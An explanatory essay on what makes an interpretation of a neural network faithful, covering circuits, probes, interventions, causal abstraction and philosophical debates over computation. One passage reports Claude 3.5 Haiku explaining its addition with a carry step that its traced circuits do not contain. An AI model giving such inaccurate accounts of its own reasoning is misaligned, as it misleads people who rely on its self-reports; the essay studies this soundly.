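# What makes an interpretation of a neural network faithful, and how faithfulness depends on what the interpretation refers to

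## What is an interpretation of a neural network, and what can be asked of it?

An interpretation of a neural network is an account of what the network computes that people can follow more easily than the network itself. It may be a wiring diagram of the parts that produce some behaviour, a short algorithm, a label for a pattern of internal activity, or a paragraph of English. Researchers want such accounts because nobody writes the rules a network follows. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that scientists can inspect and alter every number in the system, yet still understand the system as a whole poorly. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that studies networks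 from the inside to understand them better.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by coefficients called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers produce are the *activations*, which change from one input to the next. A neuron, or unit, is a place in a layer that holds one activation.

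A network with two hidden units is small enough to write out in full. Let the input be a single number *x*, and let the hidden units have the activations

h₁ = max(0, x)  and  h₂ = max(0, −x).

The weights into the hidden layer are 1 and −1, and the weights out of it are both 1, so the output is h₁ + h₂. For the input −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. For the input 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the absolute value of *x*.

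Language models have the same ingredients on a vastly larger scale. Most of them are *transformers*, in which every layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each position separately, much as the two hidden units do above. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activations after layer *n* as a running total:

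hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ).

Here h₀ encodes the input text, and A and M are what each layer's attention heads and MLP add. Because the components all add to a shared total, a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

### Circuits, probes and interventions

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. In the small network above, the unit h₁ and its two connections are a circuit for positive inputs, because removing everything else leaves the outputs for positive numbers unchanged. In transformers, the components are usually attention heads, MLPs or patterns of activation within them. For example, the well-known induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that help a model use patterns from earlier in the same text.

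A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. In the small network, a probe could easily detect the property "*x* is negative", since h₂ is above zero exactly when *x* is negative. Researchers have trained probes on language models to detect parts of speech, sentence structure and the truth or falsity of statements. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it.

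An *intervention* helps settle that. A researcher changes an internal state while the network runs and observes the effect. Setting h₂ to zero during the run on −3 drops the output from 3 to 0, but doing so during the run on 5 does not change the output. An *interchange intervention* replaces a state with the one the network has on another input. If h₂ receives its value for −7 while the network runs on −3, the output becomes 7. These results are evidence about causes, whereas a probe alone finds a correlation.

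### From target to proxy

The idea that interpreting means turning one account into another comes from philosophy. In *What is Interpretability?*, a paper mainly about medical AI, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) treat interpretation as turning an explanation that is hard to understand into one that is easier. In their view, a network's output always has an explanation, however large the network, because one can always cite the function it computes and the input it received. Added complexity makes that explanation harder to follow but doesn't remove it.

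An interpretation is a map between a *target*, which is the network or the part of it that is hard to understand, and a *proxy*, a simpler account that people use in its place when they reason about it. People also commonly call the proxy itself an "interpretation", which is harmless as long as everyone knows what it is a proxy for.

A map of this kind holds over some range of inputs. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that computes absolute values. For someone who cares only about positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is a correct proxy and simpler than "the output is the absolute value of the input", but it fails for negative inputs. They call such an interpretation local, relative to one that covers more cases.

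Work on circuits usually involves two maps in succession. The first goes from the whole network to a circuit, and claims that this circuit is responsible for the behaviour. The second goes from the circuit to an algorithm described in human terms. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), call this strategy "where-then-what". A researcher may isolate the correct components but misdescribe what they do, or accurately describe components that the behaviour does not depend on. There may also be no single correct circuit, because several circuits in one network can produce the same outputs, a finding that *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* takes as its starting point.

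In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum as roughly 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. The components along these routes form the circuit, and the algorithm is to estimate the size, work out the last digit, and combine the two.

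Some recent proxies are written in plain prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a system that turns an activation into a passage of English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the passage. The passage is far easier to read than a diagram of thousands of components, but it can contain false claims, as the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns. Its content also depends on which layer the activation came from, so a reader needs other evidence before relying on it.

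### Reference, usability and faithfulness

Three questions apply to any proxy. *Reference* is whether the proxy is about the network's behaviour, one component, a computation or a set of weights. *Usability* is how well a given observer, with limited time and skill, can use the proxy to predict or act. This varies between observers because, as Erasmus and colleagues remark, a radiologist may not understand what a network's engineer understands. *Faithfulness* is how well the proxy matches the structure of whatever it refers to.

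Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger form. An interpretation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as its target, and *structurally faithful* if its steps also correspond to the steps by which the target computes those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stronger form "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer, requiring the intermediate values that the explanation predicts to be close to the network's activations. For example, the formula √(x²) is a behaviourally faithful interpretation of the small network because both return the absolute value of every number. It is not structurally faithful, because the network does not square its input. On the input −3, the formula produces the intermediate value 9, but neither hidden unit takes that value.

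An interpretation can do very well on one of the three questions and fail on another. The clearest example is a network taken as an interpretation of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, which is the complete trace of its computation on a given input. The trace is also a formal proof that this input leads to this output. It has the right target and is completely faithful, but for a language model it is useless, because a reader would have to work through billions of multiplications and would learn only that the input produces that output.

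A proxy can leave out detail without getting anything wrong. For example, "this network returns the absolute value of its input" doesn't mention hidden units, but it is true for every input. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so explanations of complicated models must be wrong somewhere. This is true of a second model that imitates the first imperfectly, but not of every explanation. It is harder to say what a proxy can omit and still be structurally faithful.

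An interpretation that matches outputs well may still not be usable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) grades explanation methods by building a predictor from their explanations and testing how well it performs. The paper acknowledges that a method would score well but not help a practitioner if it spread its predictive content over forty features.

Failures of reference are easier to overlook because everything in the account can be true. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that most influence a classifier's output. In an example that Rudin discusses, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", both made from the same picture of a dog, look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which region of the picture matters, but they don't show what the classifier does with that region, which someone would need to know to understand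 why it answered "husky".

### Plausible and faithful

Researchers worry most about the remaining combination, an account that is easy to use but false. In the addition example, a user then asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, and Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That account is easy to use and predicts the right sum every time, but neither of the two routes that Lindsey and colleagues traced includes a step that carries a 1.

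In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction the field still uses. *Plausibility* is how convincing an interpretation is to people. *Faithfulness*, in their sense, is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge takes to show how the model reached that forecast. If the interpretation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge would arguably be better off without it.

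Two models can give similar outputs for different reasons, as a dispute over COMPAS illustrates. American courts use this tool in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses only the other two. Because the inner workings of COMPAS are secret, her objection establishes only that COMPAS might not use race. Given that possibility, the linear model's dependence on race is not enough to show that COMPAS depends on it.

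An interpretation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that displays a heat map over the words of a text, supposedly marking those that mattered to the model. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though every map is false about what influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human opinion of an interpretation's quality should count as evidence of faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful account at sight would already understand the model.

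The heat map also illustrates how plausibility differs from usability. It helps users guess when to trust the model, but would mislead them in another task, such as choosing which words to change to alter the output. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring an explanation's value to people by how much it improves their accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs. A merely persuasive explanation can score zero on this measure. In the same survey, they complain that current practice rewards "explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

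Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful interpretation of a modern language system and advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An interpretation might be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering, or on one group of similar inputs but not another.

### Target and content

"Reference" can also mean the relation between an internal state of the network and what that state stands for, if it stands for anything. For example, a pattern of activations may stand for the fact that a text is in French, or that a sentence is true. Philosophers call the pattern the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the space of activations and sometimes a property of the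 input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Content in this sense is distinct from an interpretation's target, which is what the interpretation is about, and philosophers disagree about what would give an internal state content.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe and labels a certain pattern of activations "this sentence is true". The target of this interpretation is the pattern, and the content, if the label is right, is that the sentence is true. If the network then processes a false sentence and produces the same pattern, it has misrepresented the sentence. The interpretation may still be entirely faithful, because it was a claim about the network. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) lists two separate requirements for a method of interpretation. It should be "faithful", meaning that it tracks features of the network under interventions, and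 "correct", meaning that the structure of its interpretations tracks the structure of reality.

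## What in a network can an interpretation refer to?

The formula √(x²) is faithful to the outputs of the small absolute-value network but not to the steps that produce them, so whether it is a good interpretation depends on what it refers to. An interpretation can refer to a network's behaviour on some set of inputs, its computation on a single input, a component or subgraph, the weights, or an algorithm that several networks share, and different facts would make it false in each case.

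### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. The *computational* level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that transform them. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The theory of the transform specifies what to compute, and the fast Fourier transform is one of several ways to compute it. An algorithm can also have many implementations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

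At the computational level, the small network computes the absolute value function. Its algorithm separates the positive part of the input from the negative part and adds the two. Its implementation is the multiplications by 1 and −1, along with the chip that performs them.

Marr thought the levels were only partly independent. The choice of algorithm depends on the problem and the hardware, but the problem doesn't depend on the algorithm or the hardware. A formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip can therefore share one function but work quite differently, so an account that is right about the function may be wrong about both the algorithm and the hardware.

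Researchers disagree about which level of analysis circuits belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place them at the implementation level, by analogy with circuits in the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for matrix multiplications and hardware, and put explanations of a network's internal steps at the algorithmic level. The disagreement is partly about words, but a circuit diagram can describe a network at either level. It may only list the parts that matter, or it may also describe the steps they perform.

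Marr's levels of analysis don't settle which interpretation of a network is right. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that anyone can apply the levels trivially to a trained network, by calling its activations the representations and the whole computation from input to output the algorithm. A researcher who wants to say anything more informative at the algorithmic level already needs an interpretation.

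### Five targets

An interpretation of *behaviour* refers to pairs of inputs and outputs, and it is false if it gets the output wrong for any input it claims to cover. Marr's computational level is similar, but it also includes the problem a system is supposed to solve, even if the system solves it badly. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. "It counts the letters" is therefore false of the model's behaviour on lists of 29, although it describes the task correctly.

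An interpretation of *one computation* refers to what happened between one input and its output. It is false if it includes a step that did not happen, even if it ends with the right answer. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but falsely said it had carried the 1. What the network does on other inputs does not make such an interpretation false. On the input 5, the small network passes its input through h₁ and h₂ contributes nothing. That description of the run is true even though only h₂ contributes on the input −3.

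Claims about what contributed to a result can be hard to test, even for a single run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses cases in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. If either of two components would have produced the output alone, removing only one does not change the output. A researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

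A claim about a *component* is false if the component does something else. For example, "h₂ is active only on negative inputs" would be false if h₂ were above zero for some positive input. A claim that a subgraph carries out a behaviour is false if removing everything else changes the behaviour. It is less clear what the name of a circuit refers to. *Philosophy of science*, an unsigned web page on interpretability, raises this question about "the IOI circuit", a well-known circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something. If the name refers to whatever components a particular test returns, two tests that return different components define two different circuits, and neither result can be wrong about "the" circuit. If the name refers to a real structure in the model, the results are fallible evidence about that structure and can contradict each other.

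In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero had the same circuit. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit was high, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule chose among them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. The claim that the two models share a circuit is therefore too vague to be true or false unless it specifies which objects to compare and how.

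The *weights* are the same on every input, so a claim about them alone needs no set of inputs. One such claim is that the two weights into the small network's hidden layer are equal and opposite. A claim about what a weight *does* depends on the inputs. For example, the weight from h₂ to the output affects the output only when *x* is negative.

Networks with different weights can implement the same *algorithm*. Suppose a second network has weights 2 and −2 into its hidden layer and ½ and ½ out of it. Like the first, it computes the absolute value by separating the positive and negative parts of the input and adding them. A description of this algorithm is therefore true of both networks, although "every weight has size 1" is true only of the first. The description would be false of a network that computed the absolute value differently, for example by squaring the input and taking the square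 root.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tested a claim of this kind on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that they fine-tuned to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". The model reached 99.7% accuracy. It saw only inputs and correct answers during training, so it could have learned to compute either this formula or the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Both procedures give the same answers, so only the model's internal states could show which one it used. If A is true while B and C are false, for example, the first procedure computes "false" for "A and B", whereas the second computes "true" for "A or C" and "false" for "B or C". Using interchange interventions, Li and colleagues found a state that acts as "A and B" and concluded that the model follows the first procedure.

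The notation used in an interpretation does not show what the interpretation refers to. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic rules, such as those of a grammar, can usefully describe the problem a network learned to solve even if the network does not work by manipulating symbols. Someone who objects that the network contains no such rules is criticising a claim about its algorithm, and the account may not include such a claim.

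### Faithful to what, and on which inputs?

Faithfulness is a relation between an interpretation and a target, so the statement "this interpretation is faithful" is incomplete. The full statement has the form

*E* is faithful to *T* on the inputs *D*.

We can't judge whether √(x²) is faithful to the small network without specifying *T*, or whether "the output equals the input" is faithful without specifying *D*. A claim about the weights alone doesn't need *D*, because it holds or fails whatever the input.

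Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying by Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe may need a much closer match between the interpretation and the network than someone who wants to steer the system roughly.

If an interpretation had to match the whole network on every input to count as faithful, few interesting claims about language models would qualify, and even some that are accurate over a definite range of inputs would fail. Li and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, answers questions about a list of ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". They tested the hypothesis that the model works out the position of the relevant statement in the list and then uses that position to retrieve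 the name. When they swapped internal states between pairs of inputs, the model behaved as the hypothesis predicted on only 24% of the pairs. The successes were mostly cases where the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and the failures were mostly in the middle. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, so this difference could not be seen from its behaviour alone. Saying where in the list the hypothesis holds is more informative than calling it "partly faithful".

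Restricting the inputs can also make a claim too easy to confirm. In the same paper, Li and colleagues looked for the part of an internal state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city. Their candidate passed only 14.3% of interchange tests overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and about 98% among Spanish-speaking ones. The high figures are weak evidence that the candidate carries the language, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", and a candidate with no information about language would pass that test too. A useful set of inputs has to include cases where rival accounts make different predictions.

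### Two inputs that are always equal

Sometimes the data contain no such cases. The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1. An internal state X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. X₂ affects only a state X₄, which has no influence on the output. In the data, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, so the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1).

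Suppose an interpretation has three variables, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, where Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. Y₂ stands for X₃, and Y₃ stands for the output. The interpretation is clearly right if Y₁ stands for X₁, but clearly wrong if Y₁ stands for X₂, which has no effect on the output.

The wrong version still passes the tests for *causal abstraction*, the relation in which interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. With no intervention, it correctly predicts that X₂, X₃ and X₅ are 0, 0, 0 on the input (0,0) and 1, 1, 1 on (1,1). Setting X₃ to 1 while the network runs on (0,0) changes the output to 1, so the three values become 0, 1, 1. Setting Y₂ to 1 in the interpretation gives the same values. The other interventions on this middle variable also match. The error appears only on a new input. On (1,0), the interpretation starts from X₂ = 0 and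 predicts 0, 0, 0, while the network produces 0, 1, 1.

The post concludes that causal abstraction can misdescribe a mechanism and that this problem probably has no easy fix. A commenter replied that any causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs, and that for any interpretation that works on a finite set of inputs, one can build a network that fits it on those inputs and violates it on one more. The author agreed, but said the complaint was not about generalisation, because the interpretation is already wrong about how the network works on (0,0) and (1,1), and its failure on (1,0) only reveals this.

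Another commenter defended interpretations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, since networks often learn mechanisms that work for typical inputs and break on unusual ones. The commenter thought such an interpretation should include its condition, X₁ = X₂. The author answered that adding the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the interpretation a good explanation of the mechanism.

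Both are right, but they describe different targets. With the condition added, "the output equals X₂" is faithful to the network's behaviour. "X₂ causes the output" is still false, because nothing connects X₂ to the output, even on the two inputs in the data. A researcher could discover this from the weights, or by changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed. The second method means running the network on (0,1) or (1,0), the inputs that the restriction excludes.

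This weakens the post's conclusion somewhat. In the example, a causal theory can avoid the error by also allowing interventions on each input separately. That is harder for a language model, because researchers do not know in advance which features of text always occur together, and separating them may produce strange inputs that the network handles differently.

A similar mistake can arise in a trained model. In the logic experiment by Li and colleagues, one internal state seemed to carry the final answer to "(A and B) or C", and passed about 78% of the interchange tests. In most of the inputs on which it worked, "A and B" was false. The answer then depends only on C, so a state that tracks only C looks like one that tracks the whole answer. The researchers could tell the two apart because they also had inputs on which "A and B" was true.

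### The ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose one privileged target for mechanistic interpretability, which they call the *ur-explanation*, from a German prefix meaning "original". It is the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the internal structures it learned. It consists of computations over representations that together lead from the input to the output. On this view, the explanation already exists inside the trained network and researchers try to extract it. They also argue that it is unique, but the existence of rival circuits makes this doubtful.

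Their stronger form of faithfulness, *explanatory faithfulness*, is the degree to which an explanation matches the ur-explanation. More exactly, an explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model *M* over a data distribution *D* to the extent that, at each layer *i*, the activations *s* that *E* gives are close to the activations *h* of the model:

sᵢ(x) ≈ hᵢ(x)  for every layer *i* and for inputs *x* from *D*.

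This definition names a target and a set of inputs, and it allows for degrees.

But the definition does not rule out the wrong interpretation in the equal-inputs puzzle. On (0,0) and (1,1), an explanation that derives X₃ from X₂ always gives the right value for X₃, so its activations match the network's at every layer. Because the definition compares only values, it cannot exclude an explanation that is wrong about which value depends on which. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a stronger requirement, that the explanation's causal structure be faithful to the model's at each stage. This requirement excludes the interpretation, since the network has no causal link from X₂ to X₃.

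### Does every layer have to match?

The layer-by-layer requirement also seems too strict for higher-level interpretations. The algorithm "separate the positive and negative parts, then add them" is equally true of the original small network and the version with weights 2 and −2. But for the input −3, h₂ is 3 in the original network, which matches the algorithm, and 6 in the second, so the algorithm fails a direct comparison of activations there. An extra layer that merely copied h₁ and h₂ would also break the layer-by-layer match, because one step of the algorithm would then correspond to two layers.

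Read literally, the requirement favours the complete trace of the computation, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves assign the trace to the implementation level. They also say that the features a network computes with are generally not its individual neurons. Comparing a feature-based explanation with the network's activations therefore requires some translation between the two.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to form a causal chain from input to output without unexplained gaps. Without such a strict standard, researchers could keep the few steps that happened to fit and ignore the rest.

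Causal abstraction is a more lenient standard. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability aims to find intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. The standard definition does not require every variable in the network to have a counterpart in the interpretation, as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues' account of the logic task, for instance, has only a handful of variables, located at a few places in a twelve-layer model. To make sure that an interpretation has not left out something that matters, researchers should also intervene on the omitted parts and check that they do not affect the computation it describes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* reports that most existing methods skip this check and rely on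 the researcher's own list of relevant variables.

This suggests a better requirement for higher-level accounts. Each step in the account should correspond to something the network does, the steps should depend on each other as the corresponding parts of the network do, and the parts left out should make no difference on the stated inputs. How to pair steps with internal states is a problem for the formal theory. An account with no intermediate steps, such as "this network returns the absolute value", makes no claim about structure, so it can be assessed only for behavioural faithfulness.

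Whether part of a network makes a difference depends on the inputs. For positive inputs, one can describe the small network as copying its input through h₁ and leave out h₂. Swapping the value of h₂ between runs on positive inputs changes nothing, because h₂ is always 0 in those runs, but setting h₂ to 4 raises the output by 4. The description is faithful to what the network does on positive inputs, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when h₂ takes a value that no positive input produces.

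## When do two interpretations count as the same?

When two researchers describe the same part of a network in different words, one may know something the other does not, or they may differ only in notation. Telling these cases apart requires a standard for when two interpretations are the same.

### Sense and reference

The logician Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), distinguished a name's *reference*, the object it picks out, from its *sense*, the way it presents that object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but the first presents it as a body visible before sunrise and the second as a body visible after sunset. This difference explains why "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery in astronomy, whereas "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial.

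In these terms, the target of an interpretation is its reference, and two interpretations of one target can differ in sense. For example, researchers name attention heads both by position and by function. In GPT-2 small, "head 5.5" is the sixth head in the sixth layer, since the numbering starts at 0. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, list it among the heads that matter for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Ann gave the keys to" with "Tom". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the IOI circuit in 2022, classified the same head by function as an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and picks up what came after it.

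The two descriptions refer to the same head but support different predictions. A researcher can use "head 5.5" to find where to intervene and to infer that the head can use only what earlier layers have computed, but not to infer what the head does with that information. Knowing that it is an induction head, a researcher can predict that if "Tom Baker" appears early in a text and "Tom" appears again later, the head will attend to "Baker" and make it a likelier next word, but can't tell where the head is in the network. If further training changes what the head does, "head 5.5" will still refer to the head in that position, but "induction head" will no longer describe it.

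A description by function can also be too narrow. Sun and Toneva looked for the heads that matter when GPT-2 identifies parts of speech from a few examples, and heads 0.1, 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9 turned up again. Someone who knew head 5.5 only as "the head that detects the repeated name" would be referring to the right head but would have no reason to expect it to matter in a task without names.

### One unit, two logical functions

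Two descriptions of the same target can seem to contradict each other. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either low or high, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. To describe the unit as a logic gate, we have to choose which state stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

| Input a | Input b | Output | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
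| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we read high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes AND. If we read high as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. The unit is the same under both readings, so every intervention on it has the same effect.

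Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns any gate *g* into its *dual*:

g*(p, q) = not g(not p, not q).

For AND, this gives "not (not p and not q)", which is the same as "p or q". Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, note that the problem affects twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates. The other four copy or reverse one of their inputs.

The same problem arises in arithmetic. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, describes a device that adds numbers but also multiplies if its users read each number *x* as 2ˣ. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 then becomes the product 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths and reads the total as a product from the markings on the scale.

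Relabelling could also produce a spurious disagreement about a language model. Li and colleagues concluded that their fine-tuned GPT-2 evaluates "(A and B) or C" by first working out "A and B". If we swap the labels "true" and "false" throughout, the same states and connections compute "(A or B) and C", so both formulas describe the same mechanism. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" is a rival account because it requires different intermediate states.

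### Does content help decide which computation it is?

Philosophers disagree about whether the unit really computes one of the two functions. On the *semantic view*, what a system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. Mark Sprevak, Oron Shagrir and Michael Rescorla have argued for versions of this view. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) presents Sprevak's argument, which uses a gate like the one above. To say whether the gate computes AND or OR, one needs to know at least whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0.

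Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, adds a case in which the choice seems to affect an explanation. A gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low, the mirror image of the unit above, controls an arm with two pressure sensors. In one set-up, pressure produces a high voltage and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. Shagrir thinks we would explain the first arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second's by saying that it computes AND. Since the gate is the same in both, the difference must come from something outside it, and Shagrir proposes that it comes from what the voltages represent.

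The philosopher Frances Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference outside the gate is causal. The sensors send different voltages in the two set-ups, and the gate responds to each voltage as it always does. Egan argues that specifying those responses leaves nothing for content to determine.

The wiring explains why the arms behave differently, as Egan says, but it doesn't determine a single logical function either. "The arm moves if either sensor detects pressure" is equivalent to "the arm stays still only if the left sensor detects nothing and the right sensor detects nothing". The first sentence uses OR and the second uses AND, but they differ only in which events they treat as positive, and either one is enough to predict exactly when the arm moves.

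On the *structural view*, a system's causal organisation alone determines what it computes. Piccinini argues in *Computation without Representation* (2008) that functional properties identify computational states, and that an account of the mechanism can specify those properties without mentioning meaning. Dewhurst applies this approach to the gate. He accepts that nothing in the gate makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but holds that its computation is still settled, because the computation is the pattern of input and output voltages. On his view, the gate and its mirror image perform different computations, because anyone could tell them apart if both were in the same system.

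On the structural view, physical structure alone determines which computation a device performs. Dewhurst admits that this may mean no two devices ever perform the same computation, because no two are physically identical. Fresco and Miłkowski avoid this result by comparing devices only on how many distinct types of state, or *digits*, they process, how many processing units they have, and how their input digits relate to their output digits. By this standard, a small shift in a device's voltage ranges doesn't change its computation, and an electrical gate can perform the same computation as a hydraulic one.

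However, comparing separate devices also requires pairing up their digits. Suppose a hydraulic gate produces a strong flow only when both inputs are strong. It matches the unit in the table if strong corresponds to high, and the mirror image if strong corresponds to low. The structure alone gives no reason to prefer either pairing. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares this problem to one about the complex numbers *i* and −*i*, which can be swapped without changing the structure of the number system.

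Neural networks that use the function tanh have the same symmetry, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If you reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden tanh unit, along with the constant added to its input, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the unit is now low wherever it used to be high. It would be odd to say that the network had acquired a new algorithm, so a sensible comparison of two networks should ignore this kind of reversal.

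### Labels and groupings

The semantic view has a better argument that doesn't depend on relabelling. A unit that averages two inputs, each either 0 or 1, outputs 0, ½ or 1. If we group ½ with 0, the output counts as high only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes AND. If we group ½ with 1, it computes OR. Larger numbers stand for "true" in both descriptions, but the line between high and low is in different places, so neither description is a relabelling of the other.

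In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir bases his case for the semantic view on a gate like this one, with low, medium and high voltages. He grants that changing the content often doesn't change the computation. If the digits 0 and 1 in a calculator stood for apples and oranges, it would perform the same computation. But content can also affect which physical states we group together, and a different grouping gives a different computation. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* calls this the "master argument". Papayannopoulos and colleagues also treat choosing a grouping and choosing labels as separate problems.

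Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop a version of the structural view. They ask whether consciousness could be computational, and they reply to critics who say that computation exists only relative to an observer. Part of their reply, which applies to any computing system, distinguishes the labels an observer assigns from the causal organisation the system has anyway. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, but once engineers have fixed the voltage ranges, whether that voltage opens a gate depends on the device. Their test is that a property belongs to the system itself only if it survives every relabelling that leaves the system's dynamics and its responses to interventions unchanged.

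The test gives a clear result for AND and OR, though Ma and Kanai don't apply it to them. "This unit computes AND" fails, because swapping the labels makes it false. The weaker statement "there is a state that the output takes exactly when both inputs take it" passes. For the unit in the table, that state is high, and for the mirror image it is low. An exclusive-or gate, whose output is 1 when its inputs differ, has no such state. So the unit belongs to the AND/OR pair and not to the exclusive-or pair however its states are labelled, but whether it computes AND or OR depends on the labels. This answers Sprevak's example without using content to decide the computation.

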